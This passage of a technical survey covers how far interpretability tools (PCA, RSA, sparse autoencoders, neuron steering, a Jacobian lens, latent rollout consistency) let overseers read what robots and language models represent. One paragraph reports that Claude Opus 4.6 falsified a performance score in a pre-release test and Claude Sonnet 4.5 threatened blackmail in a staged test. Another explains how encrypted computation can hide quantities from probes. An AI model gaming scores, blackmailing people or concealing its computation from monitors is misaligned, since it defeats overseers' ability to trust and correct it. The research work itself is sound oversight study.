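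| Inputs | Network A's two units | Network B's two units | Exactly one on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both off | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | No |
| Only the first on | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | Yes |
| Only the second on | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Yes |
| Both on | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | No |

Both networks always give the right answer. But A represents the two "yes" cases identically and B represents the two "no" cases identically, so no function can turn either network's code into the other's. If the four inputs are equally common, the answer explains only a third of the variance in each network, even though each code serves only to compute that answer. By contrast, the natural ways of coding a linear feature are all equivalent up to a linear transformation.

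To account for this, the researchers measured the variance explained by every combination of the hard feature's inputs, not only by the answer. When the network had learned both features at once, a large gap remained. When it had learned the hard feature first, the gap disappeared, and in some cases the hard feature explained slightly more variance. The two causes together therefore explain most of the difference. But this measure requires knowing which inputs a feature depends on, which an overseer searching for unknown features doesn't know.

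In another experiment, some features were present in half the training examples and others in a tenth. The network computed all of them perfectly, but the rare ones explained less variance than common ones of the same difficulty. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the network learns common features earlier because they affect more of its training updates. Part of the effect may be arithmetic. If a feature occurs with probability p and always shifts the activations by the same amount, its variance is proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for a feature present half the time, 0.09 for one present a tenth of the time, and 0.001 for a hazard that occurs in one scene in a thousand.

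Simple features aren't always exaggerated, so an analyst can't correct for all this by assuming that they are. In one experiment, ResNets, a common type of image network, learned an object's colour fastest and its shape slowest, but represented shape more strongly than colour. In the original task, a popular training algorithm combined with dropout produced a slight bias towards the hard feature. In transformers, features that the model had to report earlier in its output usually accounted for more variance.

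### Similar scores for different computations

These biases also affect RSA. With ordinary distances over the four possible scenes, the robot from the start of this section has a similarity of 0.998 to a robot that represents only the lighting and −0.44 to one that represents only people.

Lampinen and colleagues report the same pattern in trained networks. Networks that computed both the easy and the hard feature looked very similar to those that computed only the easy one, and very different from those that computed only the hard one. Networks trained on several hard features looked less like one another than like networks trained on easier features of the same inputs. The two networks in the table show how this can happen, since they give the same answers but have a similarity of −0.79.

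A company might use RSA to check whether a retrained robot still matches an approved version. The new robot could score high even if it had lost its representation of people, and a low score might mean only that it computed the same things differently. Switching from ordinary to cosine distance gave qualitatively similar results in the 2024 experiments. Ignoring variance altogether isn't a good solution either, because many directions in a network's activations are just noise. In the easy-and-hard network, for example, at most two directions can affect the output.

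### Computing on encrypted numbers

Lampinen and colleagues use homomorphic encryption, a way of computing on encrypted data, to show how far a system's activations can diverge from what it computes. For example, a toy scheme that handles only addition could encrypt a number from 0 to 99 by adding a secret key and keeping the last two digits. With keys of 71 and 45, the number 12 becomes 83 and the number 30 becomes 75. A computer that has neither key can add 83 and 75 to get 158, and keep 58. Someone who has both keys can then subtract their sum, 116, from 58 and add 100 to get back into range, which gives 42, the sum of 12 and 30.

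Fully homomorphic encryption schemes allow any sequence of additions and multiplications, and every intermediate result stays encrypted. A system can therefore use a quantity throughout a calculation without holding it in a form that PCA or a linear probe could read, so failing to find a readable code for a feature can't prove that the system doesn't use it.

The argument shows only what is possible. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses, and Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may push trained networks towards simpler codes. A robot's motors need unencrypted commands, so a network that worked this way would have to decrypt its computations somewhere before its output. An overseer with access to all its weights could in principle find that step.

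### What the analysis can still show

Lampinen and colleagues think the biases mainly threaten the completeness of representation analysis, because researchers may study the features that give strong signals and neglect others that matter just as much. They don't conclude that people should stop analysing representations. The easy feature that PCA found does affect the network's behaviour, and the networks that looked alike did share a computation.

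Interventions don't fully solve this, because researchers usually choose what to alter with the same biased tools. A strong edit to one feature can also overwhelm the effects of others, which makes one mechanism look like the only one. Lampinen and colleagues recommend cataloguing the system's behaviour as completely as possible and checking whether the features found so far account for it. In the small network, editing the easy feature never changes the second answer, so the researcher can infer that something else must control it.

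Suppose the delivery robot slows down for people but not for boxes, and none of the features an officer has found affects this. The officer then knows they have missed something. But if the robot treats people and boxes alike, there is no difference in behaviour to prompt a search, even if its latent state distinguishes them.

### What a sparse autoencoder learns to keep

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) produce a list of features that people can inspect one by one. Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, use a version that first turns a vector of activations h into a code z, then rebuilds the activations as ĥ:

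z = BatchTopK(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

The W and b terms are weights that training adjusts. BatchTopK keeps only the largest entries across a batch of examples, an average of 64 per example in this case, and sets the rest to zero. Each entry of z controls one feature in the dictionary. Training minimises

L = average of ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ L_aux,

where L_aux is an extra term that revives features that have stopped activating. Earlier SAEs used a penalty on the size of the code to keep it sparse.

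Squared error weights features by their variance, regardless of their importance. In the lighting example, an SAE that left out the lighting would add 9 to the average squared error, while one that left out the person would add only 1. If the lighting number were ±32 instead of ±3, an SAE that left out the person would still explain 99.9 per cent of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues argued in 2024 that SAEs may miss important low-variance features for this reason, but they did not test this on an SAE.

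SAEs are still worth using because they need no labels and let researchers score each feature they find separately from the others. Jin and colleagues cite earlier work on large language models in which SAE features captured abstract and safety-relevant concepts, and changing those features changed the model's behaviour. An SAE can therefore show an overseer a feature they had not thought of, even if it misses others.

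### Accurate reconstructions, failed tasks

Researchers can test whether an SAE has kept the information a robot needs by replacing the activations in the robot's model with the SAE's reconstruction and letting the robot continue its task. Jin and colleagues did this with two vision-language-action models on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm.

| Where the SAE was inserted | Variance explained | Success without the SAE | Success with the SAE |
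|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, layer 0 | 91.1% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 16 | 99.9% | 68.0% | 0.0% |
| OpenVLA, layer 31 | 99.5% | 68.0% | 34.8% |
| π0.5 vision-language model, layer 11 | 96.3% | 96.8% | 97.8% |
| π0.5 action expert, layer 17 | 95.9% | 96.4% | 97.2% |

The share of variance an SAE explained was a poor guide to whether it kept the information the robot needed. The SAE at OpenVLA's layer 16 explained 99.9 per cent of the variance, but the robot never succeeded, while the SAEs for π0.5 explained less and the robot did as well as before.

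This doesn't show that the SAE missed a particular feature in OpenVLA. OpenVLA expresses each action as seven tokens and chooses each token from 256 values, so a small error can make it choose the wrong value. Jin and colleagues found that the robot typically ended up barely moving. Its camera then showed the same scene again, so nothing prompted it to resume moving. π0.5 outputs continuous movements, which tolerate small errors better.

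Grant and colleagues found a more specific loss in π0.5, whose action expert handles the next 50 movements as 50 tokens, each with its own activation vector. When the SAEs averaged over these tokens, the success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 per cent, although the normalised reconstruction error was at most 0.05. They say averaging removes the difference between approaching an object, handling it and finishing the task. An error score calculated on the averages would not reflect this loss, because the differences between tokens are removed before the SAE receives its input.

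Averaging harms only some models. In a separate comparison, π0.5 had a success rate of 81 per cent with SAEs that processed each token individually and 3 per cent with SAEs that averaged. The corresponding rates were 80 and 7 per cent for OpenVLA-OFT, and 67.2 and 66.4 per cent for SmolVLA. The paper's results for X-VLA and GR00T conflict. The comparison shows no loss from averaging, but another passage describes a collapse that disappears when the researchers change how they write the reconstruction back into the model.

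Grant and colleagues also tried a training objective that compares the codes of successive time steps. It made successive codes almost identical, raising their cosine similarity from 0.86 to 0.997. The SAEs still explained at least 97 per cent of the variance in three of the models, but success fell in every model tested. An overseer who chose SAEs by reconstruction error could therefore pick one that barely distinguishes the stages of a task.

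### Finding features through the robot's movements

Instead of labelling features by hand, Jin and colleagues looked for those that change when the robot does something noticeable. Their method has four steps:

1. Record many runs of the robot, and mark the moments at which its gripper's path turns, using the fewest points that reproduce the path within a set tolerance when joined by straight lines.
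2. Group these moments into events, such as grasping or releasing, by the camera images, the robot's state and how far the task has progressed. Discard events that occur in fewer than half the runs of a task.
3. Score every SAE feature by how closely its activity around an event resembles a brief pulse, a step up or a step down.
4. Turn off each high-scoring feature while the robot works, and measure the change in its success rate.

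In the last step, they change the activations by only the difference that the edit makes to the reconstruction:

h′ = h + Dec(z′) − Dec(z).

Dec is the SAE's decoder, and z′ is the edited code. Anything the SAE fails to reconstruct stays in h′, so the robot doesn't fail merely because the SAE is inaccurate. This lets researchers test the features the SAE has found, but not what it missed.

In layer 31 of OpenVLA, turning off one of the five features most closely aligned with events lowered the success rate by an average of 19.2 percentage points. Turning off one of the five features with the highest average activity over the whole task lowered it by only 4.5 points, and turning off random features made almost no difference. The two rankings had only 5 per cent of their features in common, so the most active features were mostly different from the ones that mattered most for the task.

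The method was less useful on π0.5. Turning off a single feature in its vision-language model hardly affected success under any ranking. In its action expert, turning off a feature lowered success by 81 to 96 points whether the feature was picked by event or by average activity, so the event scores didn't single out the important features. The method can also miss influential features. When Jin and colleagues amplified a randomly picked feature by half, the arm lifted a bowl 6.1 centimetres higher and still succeeded in all 30 trials.

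The method derives events only from the gripper's path. Jin and colleagues note that it would therefore miss an object slipping in the gripper if the arm kept moving as before. It would also miss a person walking up to a robot that didn't react, a case an overseer would particularly want to detect.

### Steering robots by a concept

Other studies look for a direction that represents a concept and push the activations along it. Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, chose not to use SAEs because SAEs need a lot of data, and public robot datasets are small and probably don't cover every concept a VLA retains from its earlier training on images and text.

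Häon and colleagues used individual neurons instead. Each neuron in a transformer's feed-forward layers adds a fixed vector to the output, scaled by the neuron's activity. They identified neurons associated with ideas such as "slow" or "up" by checking which words each neuron's vector makes more likely. They then held a group of these neurons at a fixed activity while the robot worked.

In tests on a real arm running π0-FAST, with ten runs per condition, activating the "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy lower, and activating the "slow" neurons made it move more slowly. Adding the words to the instruction had less effect, and activating random neurons made little difference. Activating the "high" and "fast" neurons also changed the movements little. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already have treated its normal movements as high and fast. The method can only find concepts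 that have a word and that individual neurons represent fairly cleanly.

Grant and colleagues raise a further problem with steering studies that edit one feature while the task stays the same. In the training data, an object usually appears in the same location, so a feature that looks like "bowl" may stand for the place where the bowl usually is. Jin and colleagues partly address this with a test on a real robot arm. They told the arm to approach either red or yellow chips and varied the layout, so that it had to find the right ones by sight. Suppressing selected features in the last layer of the action expert left the arm farther from the correct chips. They don't claim that they can control which colour the arm approaches.

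### What a language model can put into words

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper from the AI company Anthropic, describes a set of representations that take up little of a model's activity but strongly affect its reasoning. The researchers find them with the Jacobian lens, which measures how a small change in the activations at one layer would affect the words that the model produces now or later. The effect is averaged over positions and about a thousand prompts:

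J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t], for t′ ≥ t.

Here h_ℓ,t is the activation vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the last layer's vector at the same position or a later one. Multiplying an activation vector by J_ℓ and then applying the model's usual output step gives a ranked list of words. The paper defines the "J-space" as the set of activation vectors that can be formed by combining a few of these word directions.

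At any moment, the J-space contains only dozens of concepts and makes up under 10 per cent of the model's internal activity, according to *A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the paper. In one test, researchers gave Claude the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The lens showed "spider", which was not in the prompt. When they replaced the "spider" direction with "ant", Claude's answer changed from 8 to 6, so here again a small part of the activations determined the output.

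The researchers then removed the most active J-space contents throughout the text. Claude still wrote fluently, answered multiple-choice questions and extracted facts from passages about as well as before. Its performance on multi-step reasoning fell almost to zero, and its summaries and rhyming poems became worse than those of a much smaller model.

An overseer who reads only the J-space could miss representations that Claude uses. In one test, the researchers gave Claude a Spanish passage and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the J-space. Claude then named the language as French and gave Victor Hugo as a famous author who wrote in it. But when they asked Claude to continue the passage, it wrote fluent Spanish. Claude must therefore also represent the language outside the J-space and use that representation to continue the text.

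Anthropic reports that the lens can reveal things a model's output does not. While Claude Opus 4.6 was falsifying a performance score in a pre-release test, the lens showed the word "manipulation". In a staged test that tempted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to blackmail an executive, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When the researchers suppressed these and related words, the model threatened blackmail in some runs, which it had never done before.

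A concept's absence from the lens is harder to interpret. The basic version covers only concepts that correspond to a single token, and its output is mostly unreadable in roughly the first third of the layers. Routine skills that the model carries out without the J-space may not appear at all. Jin and colleagues also point out that the logit lens, an older method of this kind, doesn't carry over to the vision-language-action models (VLAs) that control robots, which output movements instead of words. Häon and colleagues did find word-like concepts inside VLAs, but braking for an obstacle may be a routine skill that doesn't need the J-space, more like continuing a Spanish passage than naming its language.

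## How much of the world a successful agent must represent

Since inspection can miss features that control behaviour, an overseer might instead infer what a robot represents from how it behaves. If it succeeds at many different tasks, perhaps it must have an accurate representation of the world somewhere. The theorem by Richens and colleagues supports a version of this argument. But in October 2026 Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider reported that world models which earned high rewards on simple control tasks could mispredict their own latent states just a few steps ahead.

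### Reading a model out of an agent's choices

Richens and colleagues assume that the agent fully observes an environment with finitely many states. The probability P(s′|s,a) that action a in state s leads to state s′ never changes, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth n is the number of sub-goals in the longest one. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, on every goal up to depth n, its chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times that of the best possible agent.

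Suppose a box near the edge of a shelf falls with probability P whenever a robot drives past, and staff then put it back. To find P, an overseer can offer the robot a choice between two goals:

- turn left, then drive past the shelf 50 times, with the box falling at most k times
- turn right, then drive past the shelf 50 times, with the box falling more than k times.

The robot can't influence how often the box falls, so it does best by choosing the more probable outcome. Its first turn shows which one it chose. If P is 0.1, the chance of more than four falls in 50 passes is 57 per cent, and the chance of more than five is 38 per cent. A perfect robot therefore turns right for every k up to 4 and left from 5 onwards. The overseer sees it switch at 5 and estimates P as 5/50, or 0.1.

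Each pass counts as two sub-goals, one for driving past the shelf and one for the outcome. With the first turn, 50 passes make a goal of depth 101. The theorem states that the estimate P̂ satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

For a perfect agent (δ = 0) and n = 101, the bound for a probability of 0.1 is √0.0018, or about 0.042. With a failure rate of 0.5, the bound rises to 0.06. Deeper goals can offset any failure rate below 1, so even an agent that usually fails must have learned an accurate model if its failure rate stays the same on very long goals.

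The guarantee is much weaker for rare events. If the box falls once in a thousand passes, the bound is 0.0045, more than four times the probability itself. Fifty passes then produce no falls 95 per cent of the time, so a perfect robot turns left even when k is 0, and the overseer's estimate is 0. The robot would do the same for any probability below about 1.4 per cent. A perfect robot's choices would differ from those of one that treated the fall as impossible only if the goal involved at least 693 passes, which requires a depth of 1,387. Richens and colleagues conclude that agents with limited goals or imperfect success don't have to learn every rare transition. A warehouse robot could therefore pass a long series of tests without learning about a one-in-a-thousand hazard.

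The assumption that every state can be reached from every other also excludes permanent harm. If the falling box could injure someone for life, no sequence of actions would restore the earlier state, and the proof would not apply.

The choices of an agent with only immediate goals need not reveal anything about these probabilities. Suppose a robot always picks the action most likely to produce a desired state at the next step. Its choices would also be optimal in a world where every action had the same effect, because any choice is optimal there. An outcome in that world could have any probability from 0 to 1, so the robot's choices can't narrow it down. The delivery robot that decides once whether to brake or go is even more limited because it has only one immediate goal. Richens and colleagues' proof concerns what someone can infer from an agent's choices. The agent's activations could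 still contain more information about the probabilities.

Richens and colleagues tested a simpler version of their method in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps. With goals of depth 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was 0.157 for the least experienced agents and 0.034 for the most experienced. The method worked even though all the agents failed completely at some goals, which meant the theorem gave no useful guarantee. These agents planned with explicit learned models, which the method had no access to. The experiment therefore shows that an agent's choices can reveal its model, but it doesn't show that agents built without an explicit model learn one.

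The original proof also assumes that the agent never chooses at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that do, if their failure rate is below 1/2. The limit is 1/2 because an agent that flipped a coin to decide which way to turn, then pursued the matching goal as well as possible, would succeed half the time whatever the value of P, so its choices would reveal nothing about P. The guarantee is also looser for agents that choose at random. For a perfect agent and 50 passes, the formula allows an error of about 0.08 on a probability of 0.1, and 0.034 on a probability of 0.001.

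### Recovering a model from value estimates

Many agents also contain value estimates, which can reveal more than their choices do. A Q-value, Q(s,a,g), is the total discounted reward an agent expects for goal g if it takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, use the standard relation between these values and the environment:

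Q(s,a,g) = Σ P(s′|s,a) [ r(s′,g) + γ V(s′,g) ].

The sum runs over possible next states, r is the reward, V is the value of the next state and γ is the discount. Ordinary training adjusts Q to fit the environment. Their method, P-learning, keeps the agent's Q-values fixed and adjusts a model of P until the two sides of the equation match. The floor-plan decoder for the blind navigation agent had learned about corridors from other data, but the model of P can't have learned the dynamics that way because P-learning never uses a real transition.

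The equation shows why the range of goals matters. Suppose that after the delivery robot brakes, it sees a clear path, a box or a person, and the episode ends. If its goal is a clear path, its reward is 1 for a clear path and 0 otherwise. A Q-value of 0.5 then means the path will be clear half the time, but doesn't determine how likely a box or a person is. If the robot also has the goal of finding a person, with a Q-value of 0.3, the probabilities must be 0.5 for a clear path, 0.3 for a person and 0.2 for a box.

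Each goal adds one equation like this. In a finite environment with random outcomes, Letcher and colleagues prove that as many goals as there are states are enough to identify the model for almost all reward functions. If outcomes are not random, one goal is enough for almost all reward functions, because the method only has to find the next state whose value matches. But many simple rewards are exceptions. In a maze with a reward only at the exit, two squares equally far from the exit have the same value, so the Q-values can't be used to tell which of them a move leads to.

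In practice, training on a few goals can be enough for an agent to learn an accurate model of even a continuous environment. Letcher and colleagues trained an agent on Reacher, a simulated two-jointed arm, with four goals that each specified a position for its fingertip. The model they extracted from the agent was highly accurate, even for the joints' velocities, which none of the goals specified. New policies trained entirely inside this model were close to optimal at reaching a target velocity in the real simulator. Across agents with networks of different sizes, higher return was associated with lower error in the extracted model (rank correlation −0.98).

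Presumably, velocity was recoverable because it affects where the fingertip goes next, and so the value of a state. Similarly, the Q-values of a robot rewarded for finding clear paths might distinguish a person from a box if people move out of the way more often. If neither ever moved, its Q-values would give no basis for telling them apart. The bisimulation distance also separated people from boxes when people moved out of the way more often.

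Letcher and colleagues also trained two agents to drive an underpowered car up a hill, one on position goals and the other on velocity goals. The models extracted from the two agents were about 42 times closer to each other than to the true dynamics. They take this as evidence that agents with different goals can learn similar models. But the models also share an error, some of which may come from the extraction method.

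### Faithful latent world models

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider examine the latent world model itself. Let r(s) be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state s, f(s,a) the true next state, and f̂ the learned rule for predicting the next latent state. They call the model faithful if no two states have the same latent state, and if

f̂(r(s), a) = r(f(s,a))

for every state and action. The equation requires that predicting the next latent state gives the same result as letting the environment move and then encoding it.

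The delivery robot's "clear / blocked" code is not faithful, because it gives boxes and people the same latent state. It also violates the equation if people step aside and boxes don't. After the robot brakes, "blocked" should change to "clear" for a person but not for a box, and a single prediction can't match both. Faithfulness is a much stricter standard than value equivalence, which requires only correct predictions of return.

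To test the equation, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider introduce latent rollout consistency (LRC). They encode the start of a recorded episode, then have the model predict H steps ahead from the recorded actions, without any new observations. They compare the predicted latent state ẑ(H) with z(H), the one the encoder computes from what was actually observed:

LRC(H) = R²(z(H), ẑ(H)).

This is the same R² that scores probes, written as a percentage, so 100 per cent means an exact prediction.

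An overseer can calculate LRC without labels, which makes it easier to use than a probe. But LRC compares the model's predictions with its own encodings, so an encoder that gives people and boxes the same code can still score 100 per cent. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider therefore combine LRC with probes for the physical state.

LRC also weights each latent number by its variance. In the earlier example, the warehouse lighting had a variance of 9 and the presence of a person had a variance of 1. A model that predicted the lighting perfectly but always predicted the average value for the person would have an LRC of 90 per cent.

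### High rewards with poor predictions

The tests covered DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on a pendulum, a cart with a pole and Reacher. The table shows some of the results for the cart, which has to swing its pole upright and balance it.

| Model | Input | LRC after 10 steps | LRC after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | True state | 95.2% | 81.9% | 871 |
| TD-MPC2 | True state | 97.4% | 83.4% | 878 |
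| LeWorldModel | True state | 100.0% | 99.9% | 757 |
| TD-MPC2 | One camera frame and true velocity | 79.5% | 5.0% | 865 |
| LeWorldModel | One camera frame and true velocity | 99.3% | 94.4% | 195 |

When TD-MPC2 was given a camera frame and the true velocity, its predictions were almost useless after 30 steps, but it earned nearly as much reward as it did with the true state. LeWorldModel's predictions were much better, but it failed the task.

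TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 train a controller on the task's reward, which Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest may allow task-specific shortcuts. LeWorldModel has no such controller and depends on a planner that searches its predictions. Thirty steps cover less than a second of simulated time, and swinging the pole up takes longer, so good 30-step predictions may still not extend far enough to plan the whole movement.

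LeWorldModel's reward also depended on a probe that decoded each predicted latent state into physical quantities. The researchers scored its plans from these quantities, which worked better than measuring the distance to the goal's latent state. Its rewards therefore reflect how well the model and probe worked together.

According to the paper's abstract, none of the models solves its task by faithfully modelling the environment. The camera results support this, but the claim looks too strong for LeWorldModel with the true state as input. That version, which the researchers built themselves, solved the cart task and had an almost perfect LRC over 30 steps on it.

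Camera input made predictions worse overall. Averaged over the models, LRC fell faster with images than with the true state, and approached the score of a baseline that predicts no movement. Velocity is part of the reason. The probes showed that models trained on images encode it less accurately, and on the cart task prediction errors were largest at high speeds. But supplying the true velocity didn't close the whole gap, and it didn't help DreamerV3.

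A model can also fail when its input contains the full state. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained LeWorldModel on the cart's true state, scrambled by up to three layers. The model solved the task with no scrambling or one layer, and failed with two or three. Its position error was about 0.5 per cent with one layer and over 1.5 per cent with two. The scrambling removed no information, so the difficulty was in learning a representation that the model could predict and the planner could use.

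### Three artificial failures

To see which measurements detect which faults, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also ran the cart task without a learned model. A planner tried 50 random action sequences in the true simulator, chose the best one, carried out its first action and planned again. The researchers then added increasing amounts of noise to one part of the system.

| What they changed | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe | LRC | Reward |
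|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact state, noisy predictions | Perfect | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Scrambled state, noisy predictions | Poor even without noise | Perfect | Falls | Falls |
| Noisy encoding, exact predictions | – | Stays high | Collapses | Can stay high |

Probes miss the failure in the first row because they read only the current state. Even if a probe decodes a person's position perfectly, the robot could still wrongly predict where that person will be a second later.

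In the second row, the nonlinear probe works despite the scrambling that makes the linear probe fail, but it still misses the noise in the predictions.

When the encoding is noisy, small errors in the starting state grow over the 30 predicted steps, so LRC collapses before the probe results or the reward get much worse. The reward can probably hold up partly because every action sequence the planner compares starts from the same wrong state. The planner may then mispredict where each sequence ends but still rank the sequences correctly.

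### Wrong predictions and good choices

Suppose one plan would leave a robot 2 metres from its goal and another would leave it 5 metres away. A model that predicts 12 and 15 metres is off by 10 metres on both plans but still ranks the better one first. A model that predicts 4 and 3 metres is off by only 2 metres on each but ranks the worse one first.

*When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning* (2026) measures this difference by splitting the error in predicted latent states into a part common to all candidate plans and a part that differs between them. In tests of four kinds of model on four tasks, the common part accounted for most of the squared error in 14 of the 16 combinations. In six of those 14, correcting only the part that differed ranked the plans better than correcting only the common part, even though it left more total error.

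In the same work, the researchers tested whether LeWorldModel's bad rankings came from its encoder or its predictions. When they replaced each predicted final latent state on Reacher with an encoding of what really happened, the rank correlation with the true outcomes rose from 0.464 to 0.975. The encoder had therefore kept most of what the planner needed, and the predictions caused the bad rankings. On a block-pushing task, the correlation rose from 0.193 to only 0.631, so the predictions were only part of the problem there. Training models to better predict the differences between plans has not yet produced confirmed gains in planning.

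Some designers deliberately accept inaccurate latent predictions. *VPFlow* (2026) trains a world model to predict the right values instead of the right latent states. In a simulated maze, its latent predictions were much less accurate than those of a conventional model, but its value errors were lower and it reached the goal. This trade-off may be good for the agent, but it is worse for an overseer who wants to read the predicted latent states, because training no longer pushes them to match what the encoder would produce.

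The errors may also make outcomes look better than they would be. *Biased Dreams* (2026) studied recurrent latent models that predicted future steps without new observations. Their predictions drifted towards familiar latent states, which tended to have high rewards, so the models systematically overestimated reward. They predicted reward accurately when they received new observations. An overseer who screened plans by their predicted outcomes might therefore miss unfamiliar hazards in particular, although the experiments measured reward and not hazards.

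### Whether the theorem and the tests conflict

The tests are not counterexamples to the theorem, which applies to agents that succeed at a wide range of goals. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained a separate DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 on each machine's single task, so the theorem doesn't imply that these models would be accurate. LeWorldModel trains without a task, but it failed on the cart when it had to learn from camera images, so it lacked the competence the theorem requires.

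What counts as a wide range of goals depends on how someone describes the world. If the only states are "clear" and "blocked", with fixed chances of moving between them, a robot that succeeds at every goal stated in those terms must have learned how often a blocked path clears. The theorem doesn't require it to have learned whether a person or a box was in the way.

The theorem also assumes that the agent observes everything, but a camera frame doesn't show velocity. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden variables to be equally flexible, and Letcher and colleagues' results don't cover partial observation either. Cifuentes reports an extension to partially observed environments. Most models in the tests did better with the true state, which suggests that partial observation matters a great deal for latent predictions. But partial observation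 can't explain why LeWorldModel failed on a scrambled state that contained everything.

The theorem and the tests also concern different parts of an agent. Richens and colleagues recover a model from the policy's choices, while LRC measures the rule that predicts latent states. An agent could have a poor prediction rule but a policy that reflects accurate dynamics. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the policy and value networks of TD-MPC2 and DreamerV3 may contain predictive information that compensates for the prediction rule, citing the work on P-learning. They didn't test this, but someone could by applying P-learning to those value networks.

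If the suggestion is right, an overseer who monitors predicted latent states is reading one of the less accurate parts of the system. Questioning the policy instead would take about 12,000 questions in the environment with 20 states and 5 actions. That environment has 2,000 possible transitions, and an overseer using goals with 50 tries would need about six questions per transition to find where the agent switches, halving the range of k each time. The robot would also have to accept goals such as passing a shelf 50 times with at most four falls. Because the recovered model comes from thousands of separate answers, the theorem doesn't require any single latent state to contain it.

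## When a compressed input is enough for a safe decision

A code can leave out a lot and still contain everything needed for a particular decision. The delivery robot's "clear / blocked" code merges people with boxes, but a robot that only chooses between going and braking doesn't need to tell them apart. To define this exactly, we use a loss, which assigns a number to each action in each situation, with lower numbers for better outcomes. A representation is decision-sufficient if the best rule that uses only the representation has the same average loss as the best rule that uses the full input.

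Li and Shen (2026), in *Decision Sufficiency of Learned Representation Interfaces for Safe Generative Control*, apply this test to a controller that chooses whether a language model responds to a request by asking for clarification, declining or assisting. The controller receives only a few on/off features from a sparse autoencoder (SAE) and, in some tests, the text of the policy on what the model may do, but not the request itself. If it chooses badly, the features may lack information it needs, or it may be using them badly. Engineers need to know which, because changing the controller can't make up for information it never receives.

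### One code for two requests

In Li and Shen's example, two requests fall under the same policy and produce the same code, with both features off. One legitimately asks for an acknowledgement, an accessible meeting and a referral, while the other asks for fabricated supporting documents. People rated the model's response under each of the three actions, and Li and Shen converted the ratings into losses between 0 and 1.

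| Request | Ask | Decline | Assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement, meeting and referral | 0.350 | 0.525 | 0.000 |
| Fabricated documents | 0.500 | 0.100 | 0.800 |
| Average | 0.425 | 0.3125 | 0.400 |

With full information, the best controller assists with the legitimate request and declines the fraudulent one, for an average loss of (0 + 0.100)/2, or 0.050. A controller that receives only the code and the policy has to treat both requests alike. Its best choice is to decline both, for an average loss of 0.3125. Choosing at random between actions can't do better, because the expected loss is a weighted average of the numbers in the bottom row. The gap between the two controllers is 0.3125 − 0.050 = 0.2625.

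Declining is already the best response to the fraudulent request, so the entire gap comes from declining the legitimate one. If the loss counted only harm from wrongful assistance, a controller that always declined would have zero loss, and even a code that recorded nothing would be decision-sufficient. A useful test therefore needs a loss that also counts needless refusals.

Li and Shen picked this pair after looking through their data, so it shows that such collisions happen but not how often. To measure the average effect, they group the situations that give the controller the same input, find the action with the lowest average loss in each group, and average these losses over the groups. The result is the lowest average loss any rule could achieve with that input on those situations. If every situation has some weight in the average, the gap between this loss and the loss from choosing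 the best action for each situation separately is zero only when each group has an action that is best for all its members.

### Missing information, restricted rules and imperfect fitting

A real controller can fall short for other reasons too. Li and Shen compare four average losses, which they call risks:

- R_full is the lowest risk with full information.
- R_code is the lowest risk for any rule that receives only the code.
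- R_family is the lowest risk for a rule of the permitted kind, such as a weighted sum of the features.
- R_fitted is the risk of the rule that training actually produced.

Each risk is at least as high as the one before it, and the total excess splits into three parts:

R_fitted − R_full = (R_code − R_full) + (R_family − R_code) + (R_fitted − R_family).

The table gives the parts for two controllers that received features from Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open language model, without the policy text. Another language model scored the responses.

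| Part of the excess | Cause | Remedy | Layer 17, 2 features | Layer 19, 16 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R_code − R_full | Missing information | Change the controller's input | 0.156 | 0.060 |
| R_family − R_code | Rules too restricted | Allow more kinds of rule | 0.036 | 0.047 |
| R_fitted − R_family | Imperfect fitting | Improve the training or add data | 0.011 | 0.022 |

Missing information accounts for most of the excess with two features, but for less than half with sixteen. In both cases R_full is 0.338, because even the best of the three responses often got an imperfect score. No controller can remove that part of the loss, since it can only choose among the responses the model can give.

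With the two-unit code for the dime, all of the loss comes from restricting which rules can be used. A rule that compares a weighted sum with a threshold gets at most three of the four combinations right. If the combinations are equally likely and each wrong answer has a loss of 1, R_full and R_code are both 0 and R_family is 0.25.

Li and Shen tested the second and third remedies separately on the sixteen-feature code. The controller's best risk was 0.143 above R_code when it had to make the same choice for every code, 0.047 above with weighted sums, 0.007 above with products of pairs of features added, and equal to R_code with a lookup table. In the other test, the fitting error fell from 0.130 with 16 training situations to 0.020 with 72. It fell to zero with 144, as expected, because those situations were the whole population on which the researchers measured the error. A lookup table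 would also have gaps in practice, because about a fifth of the separate test situations had codes that never occurred in the fitting data.

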